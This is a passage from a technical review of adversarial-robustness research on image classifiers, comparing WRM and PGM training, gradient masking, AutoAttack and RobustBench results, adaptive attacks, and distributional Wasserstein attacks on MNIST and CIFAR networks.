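Carlini found that DEEPSEC, a software platform for comparing attacks and defenses, implemented Mądry and colleagues' PGM training differently from the original. It mixed ordinary images into the loss, used a much smaller network, and made 20 passes through the MNIST training data instead of 83. Its developers then reported that a simpler form of adversarial training worked better, which Carlini considers incorrect and possibly a result of these changes.

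Even the results for FGSM, which takes one step and needs almost no tuning, were wrong. The developers reported that it fooled an MNIST network on 30.4% of images at a budget of 0.3. Carlini got 38.3% by running their code, and 61% by attacking the same network with another library's implementation of FGSM. His critique is an unfinished draft, but these are concrete checks of published code.

Sinha and colleagues' experiments show no sign of errors this serious. Still, they trained their own version of the PGM network, in a norm and at a budget that Mądry and colleagues had not used on MNIST. Mądry and colleagues also found that PGM training needs larger networks than ordinary training, so a small network might worsen PGM's results. It might worsen WRM's too, and only a test with several network sizes would show which method is affected more.

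Maini and colleagues show more clearly how much tuning can matter. They searched a wide range of settings for three ways of training against several norms at once. On MNIST, training on the worst of the three perturbations gave more than 40% accuracy in only 10% of the settings, while their own method gave more than 50% in about 40% of the settings. Comparing the methods at a single setting each could easily have given a misleading result.

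Their results also show how much depends on who trains the rival. They trained their own versions of Tramèr and Boneh's two methods, with the same network design and test budgets:

| Training on three norms, MNIST | Accuracy reported by Tramèr and Boneh | Accuracy reported by Maini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| All three perturbations | 49.9% | 34.9% |
| Worst of the three | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| One search over all three norms | Not tested | 58.4% |

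The new method scores 16.3 points higher than the best competing method that Maini and colleagues trained, but only 6 points higher than the best result that Tramèr and Boneh had published. The test attacks were not identical, which may explain some of the difference. Either way, a new method's lead can be much larger over a competing method trained by the same researchers than over the best version of that competing method.

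At least one reviewer of the conference version of Sinha and colleagues' paper seems to have had similar doubts. According to a summary on Packt Hub, a technology news site, reviewers gave the paper an average of 9 out of 10 and praised its quality and originality, but there was also a complaint that some key claims seemed inaccurate and that comparisons with "proper baselines" were missing. It is unclear from the summary which baselines the reviewer meant or whether the paper changed in response.

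### One small network

The MNIST ranking comes from one small ELU network. Sinha and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with ReLU activations, which most networks used at the time. In their experiment with points in the plane, WRM's decision boundary was less regular with ReLU than with ELU, so the choice of activation could also affect its performance on images.

Using ELU could also affect the infinity-norm versions of the other methods. The threshold filters that Tramèr and Boneh found rely on ReLU, whose output is exactly zero below a certain point. ELU's output keeps changing there, although it flattens out for very negative inputs, so an ELU network can imitate the threshold only roughly or with large weights. On MNIST, ELU may therefore make it harder for infinity-norm training to learn its most effective defense. These experiments don't show how large the effect is, but it would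 take little compute to find out by training all the methods on both kinds of network.

Stanford Dogs gives limited support, since Sinha and colleagues call WRM competitive there but report no clear lead.

They also report no repeated training runs or error bars for the MNIST curves, although they give standard errors for the pole-balancing experiment. The number of test images isn't a serious concern. At an error of 5%, 10,000 images give a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, so the choice of images would be unlikely to explain a gap of one or two points between two networks.

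Variation between training runs could be much larger. A second run starts from different random weights and sees the images in a different order, which can produce a noticeably different network. In Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 benchmark, FGSM training with a random start had a standard deviation of 5.3 points across three runs. If the standard deviation between runs is $s$ for both methods, the difference between their average errors over $n$ runs each has a standard error of

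$$s\sqrt{\frac2n}.$$

If the standard deviation between runs is $s=5.3$ points and each method is run once, the standard error of the difference between two methods is 7.5 points, so a five-point lead would be very weak evidence that one method is better. Results from Euclidean training at small budgets on MNIST probably vary less between runs. If $s$ were 2 points, five runs of each method would reduce the standard error to 1.3 points, and training a network this small ten times takes little compute.

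## What surviving a gradient-based attack shows

WRM's lead on MNIST also depends on the test attack. Sinha and colleagues searched for each network's mistakes with at most 15 gradient steps. If that search worked better on some networks than on others, the error curves could be in the wrong order even if the budgets, norms and tuning were matched.

### When two bounds settle a ranking

An attack gives a lower bound on a classifier's true error, and a certificate can give an upper bound. These bounds prove that one classifier is more robust than another only if the first classifier's upper bound is below the second's lower bound.

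Suppose we test classifiers A and B at the same budget, first with 15 steps of PGM and then with 1,000 steps from each of 20 starting points. We also have a certificate for each:

| | Error under 15 steps | Error under the stronger attack | Upper bound from the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| B | 15% | 16% | 25% |

After the 15-step attack, A's true error could be anywhere from 10% to 60% and B's from 15% to 25%, so either could be more robust, although A looks better. The stronger attack raises A's lower bound to 30%, above B's upper bound of 25%. B is therefore more robust at this budget, and no later attack can change that.

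Without certificates, the upper bound on each classifier's worst-case error is 100%, so attacks alone can't prove which classifier is better unless one classifier fails on every image. The case for a ranking then depends on how hard people have tried to break both classifiers.

Both situations occur with real networks. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) ran the same set of attacks on dozens of published defenses. On MNIST, at an infinity-norm budget of 0.3, one network came with a proof that its accuracy was at least 93.32%, and the attacks reduced it to 93.96%, so its true error is between 6.04% and 6.68%. Mądry and colleagues' PGM-trained network misclassified 11.50% of the images under the attacks, so it is certainly less robust at that budget.

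On CIFAR-10, a stronger attack reversed the ranking of two defenses. Under a 100-step gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss, a 2020 defense by Pang and colleagues kept 57.1% accuracy and Mądry and colleagues' network kept 44.8%. Under the full set of attacks, Pang's kept 43.5% and Mądry's kept 44.0%. It is still unproved which network is more robust, but the original 12-point lead was clearly not real.

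### How gradients can mislead

Gradient masking occurs when gradients mislead the attacker although harmful perturbations still exist. It can happen without any change to the classifier's predictions. Suppose a two-class network gives an image's correct class a score 5 higher than the other class. The probability on the correct label is 0.993, and the slope of the loss with respect to the score difference is about 0.007 in size. Multiplying all the network's scores by 100 leaves every image's predicted label unchanged, so the true error at every perturbation budget stays the same. But the score difference is now 500, and the slope is so close to zero that single-precision arithmetic rounds it to exactly zero, leaving a gradient attack that starts from that image with no direction to follow.

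Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 network with this problem. Almost every entry of its input gradient was zero. Its accuracy was 79.7% under their cross-entropy attack but 40.2% under their full set of attacks. Dividing its scores by a constant made an ordinary PGM attack much more effective.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list five symptoms of masking:

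- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones. More steps should help, so the iterative attack has probably got stuck.
- Attacks that don't use the network's gradients succeed more often than attacks that do.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the budget finds mistakes that gradient attacks miss.
- A much larger budget does not make the attack succeed more often.

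A network can have masked gradients without showing any of these symptoms, as Athalye and colleagues acknowledge. For instance, the FGM-trained networks that suffered catastrophic overfitting did not show the first symptom, because PGM fooled them far more often than FGM did.

### Nine defenses from one conference

Athalye and colleagues looked for gradient masking in nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a certificate. Seven relied on it, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly, within the threat models that the defenses' developers had chosen.

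One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The string changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Its developers combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an infinity-norm budget of 0.031. But perturbations computed on a different network reduced its accuracy to 67%, a sign that the attack on the network itself was working badly. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 30% by using the real encoding to compute the network's output and a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient.

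Another defense randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its developers measured 32.8% accuracy on ImageNet under their strongest attack and considered it computationally impossible to attack over many more random choices. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random resizings and paddings at each step, and accuracy fell to 0%. A third defense, PixelDefend, used a model of natural images to clean each input. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from a reported 46% to 9% when the attackers approximated the gradient of the cleaning step.

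Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the closest one that an image generator can produce, was the one defense that was only partly broken. The attack succeeded for 45% of MNIST images. Athalye and colleagues also found adversarial images that the generator could produce. A perfect version of the defense would have left these images unchanged, but the actual search for the closest image was imperfect and happened to disrupt some of the attacks.

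Mądry and colleagues' PGM-trained CIFAR-10 network withstood attack, keeping 47% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.031, and Athalye and colleagues found no sign of gradient masking in it. Adding thermometer encoding to PGM training lowered accuracy to 30%. The network had trained on perturbations from an attack that could not handle the encoding, so it never learned to resist stronger ones. The remaining defense, a form of adversarial training that takes less computation, also showed no masking, but it kept only about 15% accuracy at half the budget.

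Athalye and colleagues left out WRM, which was at the same conference, because its paper was one of two with "provable security claims". That was a sensible limit for a study of uncertified defenses, but it means that they did not put WRM through the test that PGM training passed. The certificate is a weak reason to skip the test for the MNIST networks, because Sinha and colleagues did not train them at a penalty that guaranteed the inner search would succeed.

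### Four attacks instead of one

The set of attacks that Croce and Hein used is AutoAttack. They designed it to need no tuning, because many inflated results came from attacks with a badly chosen step size or loss. It has four parts:

1. A version of PGM that maximizes cross-entropy and sets its own step size.
2. The same search with a different loss, aimed in turn at each of nine wrong labels.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label to a chosen wrong one.
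4. Square Attack, which tries up to 5,000 random changes to the image and uses no gradients.

An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. This matters because two attacks with the same success rate may succeed on different images. If one attack succeeds on images 1 to 3 out of ten and another succeeds on images 3 to 5, each has a success rate of 30%, but the classifier's error is at least 50%.

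The self-adjusting PGM starts with steps of twice the budget, long enough to cross the whole allowed region. In a 100-step run, it checks its progress after 22 steps, 41 steps, 57 steps and so on. It halves the step size and returns to the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the highest loss has stopped rising and the step size did not change at the last check. This lets it search widely at first and then refine the best perturbation.

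The alternative loss deals with the scaling problem. Let $z_y$ be the score of the correct label, and let $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ be the highest and third-highest scores. The basic version is

$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

If the correct label scores 5 and the next two score 3 and 1, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the loss at −0.5, so inflating a network's scores doesn't hide its mistakes. The loss becomes positive exactly when the classifier chooses a wrong label.

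Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components, and all but one were less accurate under attack than the original papers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. Accuracy fell from a reported 64.3% to 0% for one MNIST defense, and from 66.9% to 26.9% for one CIFAR-10 defense.

The results for adversarial training held up much better, although they changed the comparison between one-step and PGM training. Wong and colleagues' one-step networks used a random start:

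| Training | CIFAR-10, reported | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | MNIST, reported | MNIST, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step (Wong and colleagues) | 46.1% | 43.2% | 88.8% | 82.9% |
| PGM (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.0% | 44.0% | 89.6% | 88.5% |

On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack lowered both results by about three points and left the gap unchanged. On MNIST, it widened the gap from less than one point to almost six. One-step training no longer looks almost as good as PGM on MNIST at this budget, but the training method may not be the only cause of the gap, because the two teams trained their networks separately.

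Square Attack was mainly responsible for the lower MNIST results. On all nine MNIST networks, it was at least as successful as any of the three gradient-based attacks. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 90.6% accuracy under the best gradient-based attack and 88.6% under Square Attack. Even a well-trained MNIST network can therefore make mistakes that gradient-based attacks miss, at least at an infinity-norm budget of 0.3. The drops were smaller for networks trained against Euclidean attacks. AutoAttack reduced the reported accuracy of five such networks on CIFAR-10 by 0.1 to 3.9 points.

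Running a gradient-based attack for more steps is not a substitute for testing with several kinds of attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) proposes a one-step training method. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the trained network had 51.3% accuracy under 50-step PGM but 42.4% under AutoAttack. The PGM test therefore overestimated robustness by about nine points, which is larger than most of the differences between training methods that such tests are meant to detect.

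### The rules of a public leaderboard

RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank published networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Croce and colleagues, who run it, accept only networks that meet three conditions:

- The gradient with respect to the input is generally not zero.
- The network gives the same output every time for the same image.
- The network does not solve an optimization problem while classifying an image.

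Defenses that break these rules usually make attacks harder to run without making the classifier much more robust. Several of the ICLR 2018 defenses would break at least one. Entrants must also describe the method in a public paper and normally share the trained network, so the organizers can run the evaluation themselves. The leaderboard reports only attack results. Croce and colleagues left out certified accuracy because certificates often greatly underestimate robustness, especially for networks not trained with certification in mind.

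AutoAttack can still miss adversarial examples for a network that follows the rules. It reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 defense by Xiao and colleagues from the reported 52.4% to 18.5%. Square Attack had done much better than the gradient-based attacks, which Athalye and colleagues describe as a symptom of gradient masking. The organizers therefore ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack now gives a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks.

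RobustBench also lists the best known accuracy, meaning the lowest that any attack has reached. In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 network at an infinity-norm budget of 8/255 had 73.7% robust accuracy and 93.7% accuracy on ordinary images. Its training used 300 million synthetic images. Under the Euclidean norm, at a budget of 0.5, leading networks score roughly 80% to 85%. This budget is smaller in one sense, because a change of length 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image alters each value by only about 2.3/255. The higher scores therefore don't show that Euclidean robustness is easier to achieve in general.

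The order of the top two infinity-norm entries depends on the attack. MeanSparse adds an operation to the leading network after training, which raised its accuracy under AutoAttack to 75.3%. Another attack replaced the added operation with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, much as Athalye and colleagues had done with thermometer encoding. This lowered accuracy to 73.1%, below the unmodified network's 73.7%. The apparent gain came from making AutoAttack less effective. The same happened on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard, where MeanSparse fell from 44.8% to 42.3%, behind the leader's 42.7%.

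### Attacks fitted to a defense

An attacker designs an adaptive attack after the defense is complete, using knowledge of how it works. By 2020, nearly every new defense came with a test of this kind, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, checked whether these tests were good enough. They chose thirteen defenses from three leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen. Most were no more robust than a baseline network. The developers of twelve defenses agreed that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth had not replied to the researchers' first message.

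The successful attacks needed no new techniques, and they were simpler than the ones that had failed. Developers had often tested their defenses with an attack that broke an earlier defense, without adapting it. Others had maximized a loss that could rise without bringing the image any closer to a wrong label, so even finding its exact maximum could fail to cause a misclassification.

One of the thirteen was the defense by Xiao and colleagues on which AutoAttack gave a misleading result. It keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which outputs are kept, so the scores jump and the gradient is of little use for predicting the scores of nearby images. Its developers chose this design to defeat gradient attacks.

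Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". AutoAttack seems compatible with this conclusion because Croce and Hein present it as a minimum test, not the strongest possible attack. A poor AutoAttack result is enough to reject a claim of robustness, but a good result is much weaker evidence for one, particularly if the defense has an unusual component that nobody has attacked directly. PGM training has the advantage that many people have tried to break it. Croce and colleagues reported in 2021 that the best two attacks on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network differed by only 0.03 points, although they warned that researchers may have fitted new attacks to this much-tested network.

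AutoAttack is still the usual standard, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as RobustBench's standard tool, but some researchers have objections. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compares the qualities of many image classifiers, most of them not trained for robustness. AutoAttack pushed nearly all of those below 10% accuracy, which left little room to distinguish them, so the researchers used FGSM and PGM instead. Most of their conclusions were the same under AutoAttack. In two comparisons, robustness improved only under the weaker attacks, but the differences were not statistically significant. A smaller perturbation budget would have been better, because it would separate the networks without making the attack less reliable.

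*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, describes reliable evaluation as "contested and evolving". It cites evidence that TRADES, a widely used relative of PGM training, produces gradient masking under certain batch sizes, learning rates and other settings. The version of TRADES that Croce and Hein tested lost only about three points under AutoAttack. A sound result for one network therefore doesn't guarantee that another trained by the same method is free of masking. This applies to Sinha and colleagues' PGM networks as well as to WRM.

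### Small gradients in the WRM networks

Sinha and colleagues attribute WRM's success to small gradients near ordinary images, but both masking and real robustness can produce these. Suppose two networks have the same loss of 0.1 and the same tiny gradient at an image. One network's loss stays nearly flat for a distance of 1, while the other's stays flat for a distance of 0.3 and then jumps to 5. Only a search that reaches the jump can distinguish the two networks.

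The small distances that Sinha and colleagues measured with WRM's own attack are consistent with either explanation, because that attack hardly moves an image where the loss is flat. PGM is a better test because it takes steps of a set length unless the gradient is exactly zero. A small nonzero gradient therefore protects a model against PGM only when it points the wrong way.

Several other tests could separate real robustness from masking. Sinha and colleagues ran only some of them on the MNIST networks:

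| Test | Result that would suggest masking | What Sinha and colleagues did |
|---|---|---|
| More steps | Error keeps rising well beyond 15 steps | Used 15 steps for every iterative attack |
| Random restarts | Error rises with each new starting point | Reported none |
| Another loss | It finds many more mistakes than the training loss | Used the training loss |
| Gradient-free attack | It finds mistakes that PGM misses | Reported none |
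| Transferred attack | Perturbations made on another network work better | Reported none |
| One step against several | FGM beats PGM | Plotted both, without a table of error rates |
| Larger budgets | Error levels off below 100% | Reached 99.4% at an infinity-norm budget of 0.20, for WRM with γ = 1 |

The last result suggests that WRM doesn't cause severe masking, since PGM would then probably have kept failing on many images at large budgets. The result doesn't rule out milder masking, in which PGM finds a mistake at a distance of, for example, 0.15 but misses one at 0.08. That would shift the whole error curve to the right and make the network look more robust than it is at the small budgets where WRM does best.

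The curvature of the loss also counts against masking. At the main training penalty, the curvature was below 0.74 in every direction at 98% of the training images. Suppose this held everywhere within a distance $r$ of an image with a gradient of length $g$. The loss could then rise by at most

$$gr+0.37\,r^2.$$

For $g=0.1$ and $r=0.92$, which is 0.10 on the scaled Euclidean axis, the loss rises by at most about 0.41. A misclassified image has a loss of at least 0.69, so an image that started with a loss below 0.28 would be safe from every attack within that distance, including attacks that use no gradients. This guarantee depends on the assumption about curvature, and checking that assumption only at the image would miss a sudden jump further away, like the one at 0.3 in the example. The smooth ELU activation makes such a jump less likely, though large weights can still produce a very steep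 rise.

Recent work suggests caution in judging robustness from how gradients behave. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format as MNIST. Two kinds of network were trained on 20-step PGM, at infinity-norm budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. Durgule recorded every step of a PGM attack on 3,000 correctly classified images per network. The average loss during the attack and the change in gradient direction between steps looked similar in networks with substantially different robust accuracy. The number of steps needed to cause a mistake differed more clearly between these networks. The study didn't test WRM or measure the size of the gradients, so it is only indirect evidence about Sinha and colleagues' explanation.

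Severe gradient masking in the WRM networks seems unlikely, but these tests can't rule out a smaller effect, which could matter if WRM's lead is only a few dozen images. AutoAttack would be a good first check, and Square Attack deserves particular attention because it was very effective on other MNIST networks.

An attack fitted to WRM would also be easy to build. Tramèr and colleagues describe a method by Carlini and Wagner that maximizes a loss minus a penalty on distance, as WRM's inner search does. But Carlini and Wagner's method adjusts the penalty separately for each image until it finds the smallest perturbation that causes a mistake. Using this method with a loss based on the difference between scores would avoid WRM's tendency to stop where cross-entropy is flat.

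All five networks would need the same tests, because stronger attacks could widen WRM's lead as well as shrink it. Gradient masking is a particular risk for the FGM network because it was trained on single-step attacks. If its true error is much higher than the error measured with 15-step attacks, WRM's advantage over FGM is larger than the published curves show.

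## Later comparisons with distributional attacks and larger networks

Sinha and colleagues derived WRM from an attacker with a limit on the average squared distance, but in their main plots they test it against attackers with a limit on each image. Bai and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that researchers usually measured robustness with such pointwise attacks, even when they had justified their training methods with a distributional threat.

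Sinha and colleagues are a partial exception, because they also attacked their networks with WRM's search, which doesn't limit how far each image can move. But they fixed the penalty rather than the budget, so the attack moved images a different average distance for each network. Those tests therefore don't show how the five MNIST networks compare at the same distributional budget.

### A repeat of the MNIST comparison

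Sadeghi, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning while Respecting Privacy and Robustness to Distributional Uncertainties and Adversarial Data*, compared ERM, FGM, IFGM and WRM again on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They also tested two methods of their own, which adjust the penalty $\gamma$ during training to suit a chosen budget $\rho$, whereas WRM keeps $\gamma$ fixed. One solves the inner problem accurately and the other takes a single gradient step.

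Every form of robust training beat ERM under FGM, IFGM and PGM attacks, and the two new methods had the lowest error, so WRM no longer led. The comparison is weakened by its use of ReLU activations, for which WRM's guarantee fails at every penalty, and by the lack of a PGM-trained network. Sadeghi and colleagues also give only curves, without a table of error rates.

The training budgets were also unequal. FGM and IFGM had an infinity-norm budget of 0.1, which allows a Euclidean length of up to 2.8. The new methods had $\rho=25$, which allows a typical length of 5 if the cost is squared Euclidean distance, but they kept $\gamma$ above a minimum, so their perturbations may have been shorter than that.

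The printed formula for the PGM attack has the same slip as the formula in Sinha and colleagues' paper, and the slip is probably a misprint here too.

All three test attacks limit the change to each image, so this study also fits Bai and colleagues' description.

Two other methods are called distributional but still limit the perturbation of each image. Zheng and colleagues proposed the distributionally adversarial attack in 2018. It chooses the perturbations of all the images jointly, within the usual infinity-norm limit. In *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020), Dong and colleagues train on a distribution of perturbations around each image instead of a single one. An added term rewards variety among the perturbations and is intended to help the network resist attacks not used in training.

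In the published reviews of that paper, one reviewer thought the PGM baseline was too weak and pointed to a smaller network that had reached 56% accuracy under attack elsewhere, but raised the score after Dong and colleagues replied. Another noticed that the method did about as well without the reward for variety, which makes it less clear where its advantage came from.

### An attack with one budget for the whole test set

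To test networks against the distributional threat, Bai and colleagues built an attack that shares one budget among all the test images. At each step, it moves image $i$ in its steepest direction $u_i$:

$$x_i\;\leftarrow\;x_i+\alpha\,u_i\left(\frac{\|g_i\|_*}{G}\right)^{1/(p-1)}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is a step size and $p$ is the order of the Wasserstein distance. For the Euclidean pixel norm, $\|g_i\|_*$ is the length of the loss gradient, and for the infinity norm it is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. $G$ is an average of these gradient norms over the test set. When $p = 2$, this average is their root mean square.

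The exponent determines how unevenly the attacker divides the budget among images. At order 2 it is 1, so an image with three times the gradient norm moves three times as far. At order 4 it is 1/3, and the same image moves only 1.44 times as far. As $p$ goes to infinity, the exponent goes to 0 and every image moves the same distance. With the infinity pixel norm, this limit is FGSM if the attacker takes one step and PGM if it takes several.

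The projection also works on all the images together. Suppose the steps have moved two images by 0.6 and 1.8, a root-mean-square distance of 1.342, and the budget is 1.118. The attack shrinks both perturbations by the same factor, to 0.5 and 1.5. PGM with a limit of 1.118 on each image would leave the first perturbation unchanged and shorten the second to 1.118.

Bai and colleagues match each image to its own perturbed version, because an exact projection would have to find the closest overall matching between original and perturbed images, which takes too long. Their matching can overstate the Wasserstein distance, so the attack may not use its full budget, but it always stays within it.

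The attack also needs a different loss, because cross-entropy wastes part of the shared budget on images that are already misclassified. Bai and colleagues therefore modify the score-ratio loss from AutoAttack so that it is 0 for every misclassified image and unchanged for the rest. For example, if the correct label scores 3 and the others score 5 and 1, the original loss is 0.5 and the modified loss is 0. The gradient of the modified loss is then also 0, so the attack doesn't change the image.

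They tested leading CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench with this attack, taking 50 steps. The table gives average accuracy for attacks of order 2, with AutoAttack as the pointwise comparison:

| Pixel norm and budget | AutoAttack | Distributional, cross-entropy | Distributional, score ratio | Distributional, modified score ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity, 8/255 | 57.66% | 61.32% | 79.00% | 45.46% |
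| Euclidean, 0.5 | 75.78% | 74.62% | 78.69% | 61.69% |

A distributional attacker can always copy the pointwise attack, so a network's true accuracy under the distributional attack cannot exceed its accuracy under AutoAttack. The 79.00% is therefore the result of a weak attack. Someone who used only that loss might have concluded that the distributional threat was much milder than the pointwise one. With the modified loss, accuracy falls 12 to 14 points below the AutoAttack figure.

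### Pointwise accuracy is an unreliable guide

The RobustBench networks include examples of several training methods in this report's comparison, along with two relatives of PGM training. TRADES, the first of these, separates accuracy from stability. It minimizes

$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f(x),f(x')\big),$$

where the first term is the ordinary loss and the second measures how much a perturbation can change the network's output, whether or not that output was right. A larger $\beta$ puts more weight on stability. MART is similar but gives extra weight to images that the network misclassifies.

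Bai and colleagues list these results for an infinity-norm budget of 8/255:

| Training | Ordinary images | AutoAttack | Distributional attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One FGM step from a random start | 83.34% | 43.21% | 36.96% |
| PGM | 87.03% | 49.25% | 41.85% |
| PGM, stopped early | 85.34% | 53.42% | 43.66% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% | 40.05% |
| MART, with extra training images | 87.51% | 56.29% | 42.57% |

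TRADES is almost four points better than the first PGM network under AutoAttack and almost two points worse under the distributional attack. MART drops from first place to second. One-step training is last under both attacks, but by a smaller margin under the distributional one. These results show that a pointwise ranking can't replace a distributional one. They aren't good evidence that PGM training is better than TRADES against distributional attacks, because the networks have different sizes and the gaps are small.

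Two much larger networks are a stronger example. Both use the WideResNet-70-16 design (depth 70, width 16), but one trained with extra photographs and the other with 100 million generated images. Their accuracy under AutoAttack is nearly the same, at 66.58% and 66.11%, but under the distributional attack the first has 47.97% accuracy and the second has 59.34%.

Larger networks are more robust to both pointwise and distributional attacks. Three networks trained on the same generated images had accuracies of 58.63%, 63.44% and 66.11%, from smallest to largest, under AutoAttack, a pointwise attack. Under the distributional attack, their accuracies were 51.17%, 54.95% and 59.34%. The improvement from the smallest network to the largest was slightly greater under the distributional attack.

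The two threats already differ at small budgets, where WRM's theory applies best. When the limit applies to the average over images instead of to each image, the TRADES network loses 7 points at 2/255, 11 points at 4/255 and 13 points at 8/255.

### An estimate without an attack

These attacks took one to twelve hours per network, so Bai and colleagues also looked for a faster way to estimate accuracy under attack. Suppose a classifier labels 85% of images correctly, with an average loss of 0.3 on those and 1.8 on the rest. Turning a correctly classified image into a typical misclassified one raises its loss by 1.5. If the attacker can raise the average loss by at most 0.15, it can cause at most another 10% of the images to be misclassified, which leaves 75% accuracy.

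The average rise in loss is roughly the budget times $G$, so the estimate needs only a gradient for each image. For one common network design, the estimate took about half a second per hundred images, compared with 401 seconds for AutoAttack. At a pointwise budget of 4/255, the estimate for the first PGM network in the table was 68.7%, and a 50-step attack gave 72.2%.

Bai and colleagues call this a certified bound, but it holds only in the limit of small budgets. It assumes the loss is nearly linear over the allowed distance and the attack hardly changes the average loss within the correctly and incorrectly classified groups. At 8/255, the lower bound on accuracy was higher than AutoAttack's result for some networks, which is impossible for a true bound. The estimate is useful as a quick check at small budgets but, unlike a real certificate, it can't settle a ranking.

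### A stronger distributional attack

Bai and colleagues' attack still wastes much of its perturbation budget because it moves some images too little for them to be misclassified and others much farther than necessary. Le and colleagues avoid both problems by first finding how far each image must move to be misclassified and then choosing which images to move.

For each correctly classified CIFAR-10 image, their search works as follows:

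1. Pick the three wrong labels with the highest scores.
2. For each of them, take up to 16 steps that raise its score relative to the correct label's score.
3. When the network first makes a mistake, go back and halve the last step eight times to find a point close to the boundary.
4. Keep the nearest mistake found for any of the three labels.

The attacker then spends the shared budget on the images with the shortest distances, as in Ho-Nguyen and Wright's knapsack problem.

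On one ResNet-18, a fairly small network, Bai and colleagues' attack left 46.71% accuracy. When Le and colleagues used that attack only to suggest perturbations, then refined them and chose the best use of the budget, accuracy fell to 31.42%. Le and colleagues' own search reduced it to 25.19%, so nearly half of the accuracy left by the earlier attack was due to that attack's weakness.

The next table compares five CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255. The last two columns use Le and colleagues' search. Order 2 limits the attacker's average squared distance, and order 1 limits the average distance. The pointwise result for the one-step network comes from Bai and colleagues, and the other pointwise results are the lowest that Le and colleagues found.

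| Network | Pointwise | Order 2, earlier attack | Order 2, new attack | Order 1, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.82% | 58.72% | 42.57% | 28.53% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 70.84% | 55.57% | 38.32% | 24.87% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 65.84% | 52.38% | 40.76% | 27.69% |
| ResNet-18 | 55.54% | 46.71% | 25.19% | 12.89% |
| ResNet-18 variant, one-step training | 43.21% | 37.87% | 13.00% | 2.49% |

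Every network loses at least 25 points of accuracy under the looser limit at order 2. The one-step network keeps less than a third of its accuracy under the pointwise attacks, while the largest network keeps more than half. WideResNet-70-16 is five points ahead of WideResNet-28-10 under the pointwise attacks but about two and a half points behind it at order 2, so Bai and colleagues' weaker attack does not fully explain the reversals in their results.

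The results are similar on other datasets. Accuracy fell from 27.68% under AutoAttack to 4.09% at order 2 for a CIFAR-100 network, and from 25.26% to 2.65% for an ImageNet network tested at 4/255.

Some of this drop may come from unreasonably large perturbations, but most of the accuracy lost at order 2 must come from smaller ones. The search can change each pixel by up to four times the budget, or 32/255 (about 0.125), which is above the 0.1 that Carlini considered too large for CIFAR-10. But a perturbation of four times the budget uses sixteen times the allowed average squared distance, so at order 2 the attacker could change at most one image in sixteen that much. It could change up to a quarter of the images by twice the budget.

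The new search is no stronger than AutoAttack when each image has its own perturbation limit. It left the ResNet-18 with 58.54% accuracy, three points more than AutoAttack did, but took about 4 minutes compared with AutoAttack's 104. As with any attack, its results are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy, because a better search could lower them.

Bai et al. and Le et al. tested how networks trained mostly against pointwise attacks perform under a distributional attack. Neither group attacked a network trained with WRM, so their results don't show whether training with a Wasserstein penalty would have helped.

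### Between a penalty and a hard limit

PGM lets an image move freely up to a limit and no further, whereas WRM charges for every move and never forbids one. In *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training* (2022), Bui and colleagues put a range of methods between these two. Birrell and Shen write the cost of moving an image a distance $t$ as

$$c(t)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } t\le\varepsilon,\\ \psi(t-\varepsilon) & \text{if } t>\varepsilon,\end{cases}$$

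where $\psi$ sets the price of going past the limit. If $\psi$ is infinite, this is the hard limit in PGM training. If $\varepsilon=0$ and $\psi(t)=t^2$, it is WRM's cost. Anything between them is a soft limit, which an image may cross if there is an especially harmful perturbation just outside.

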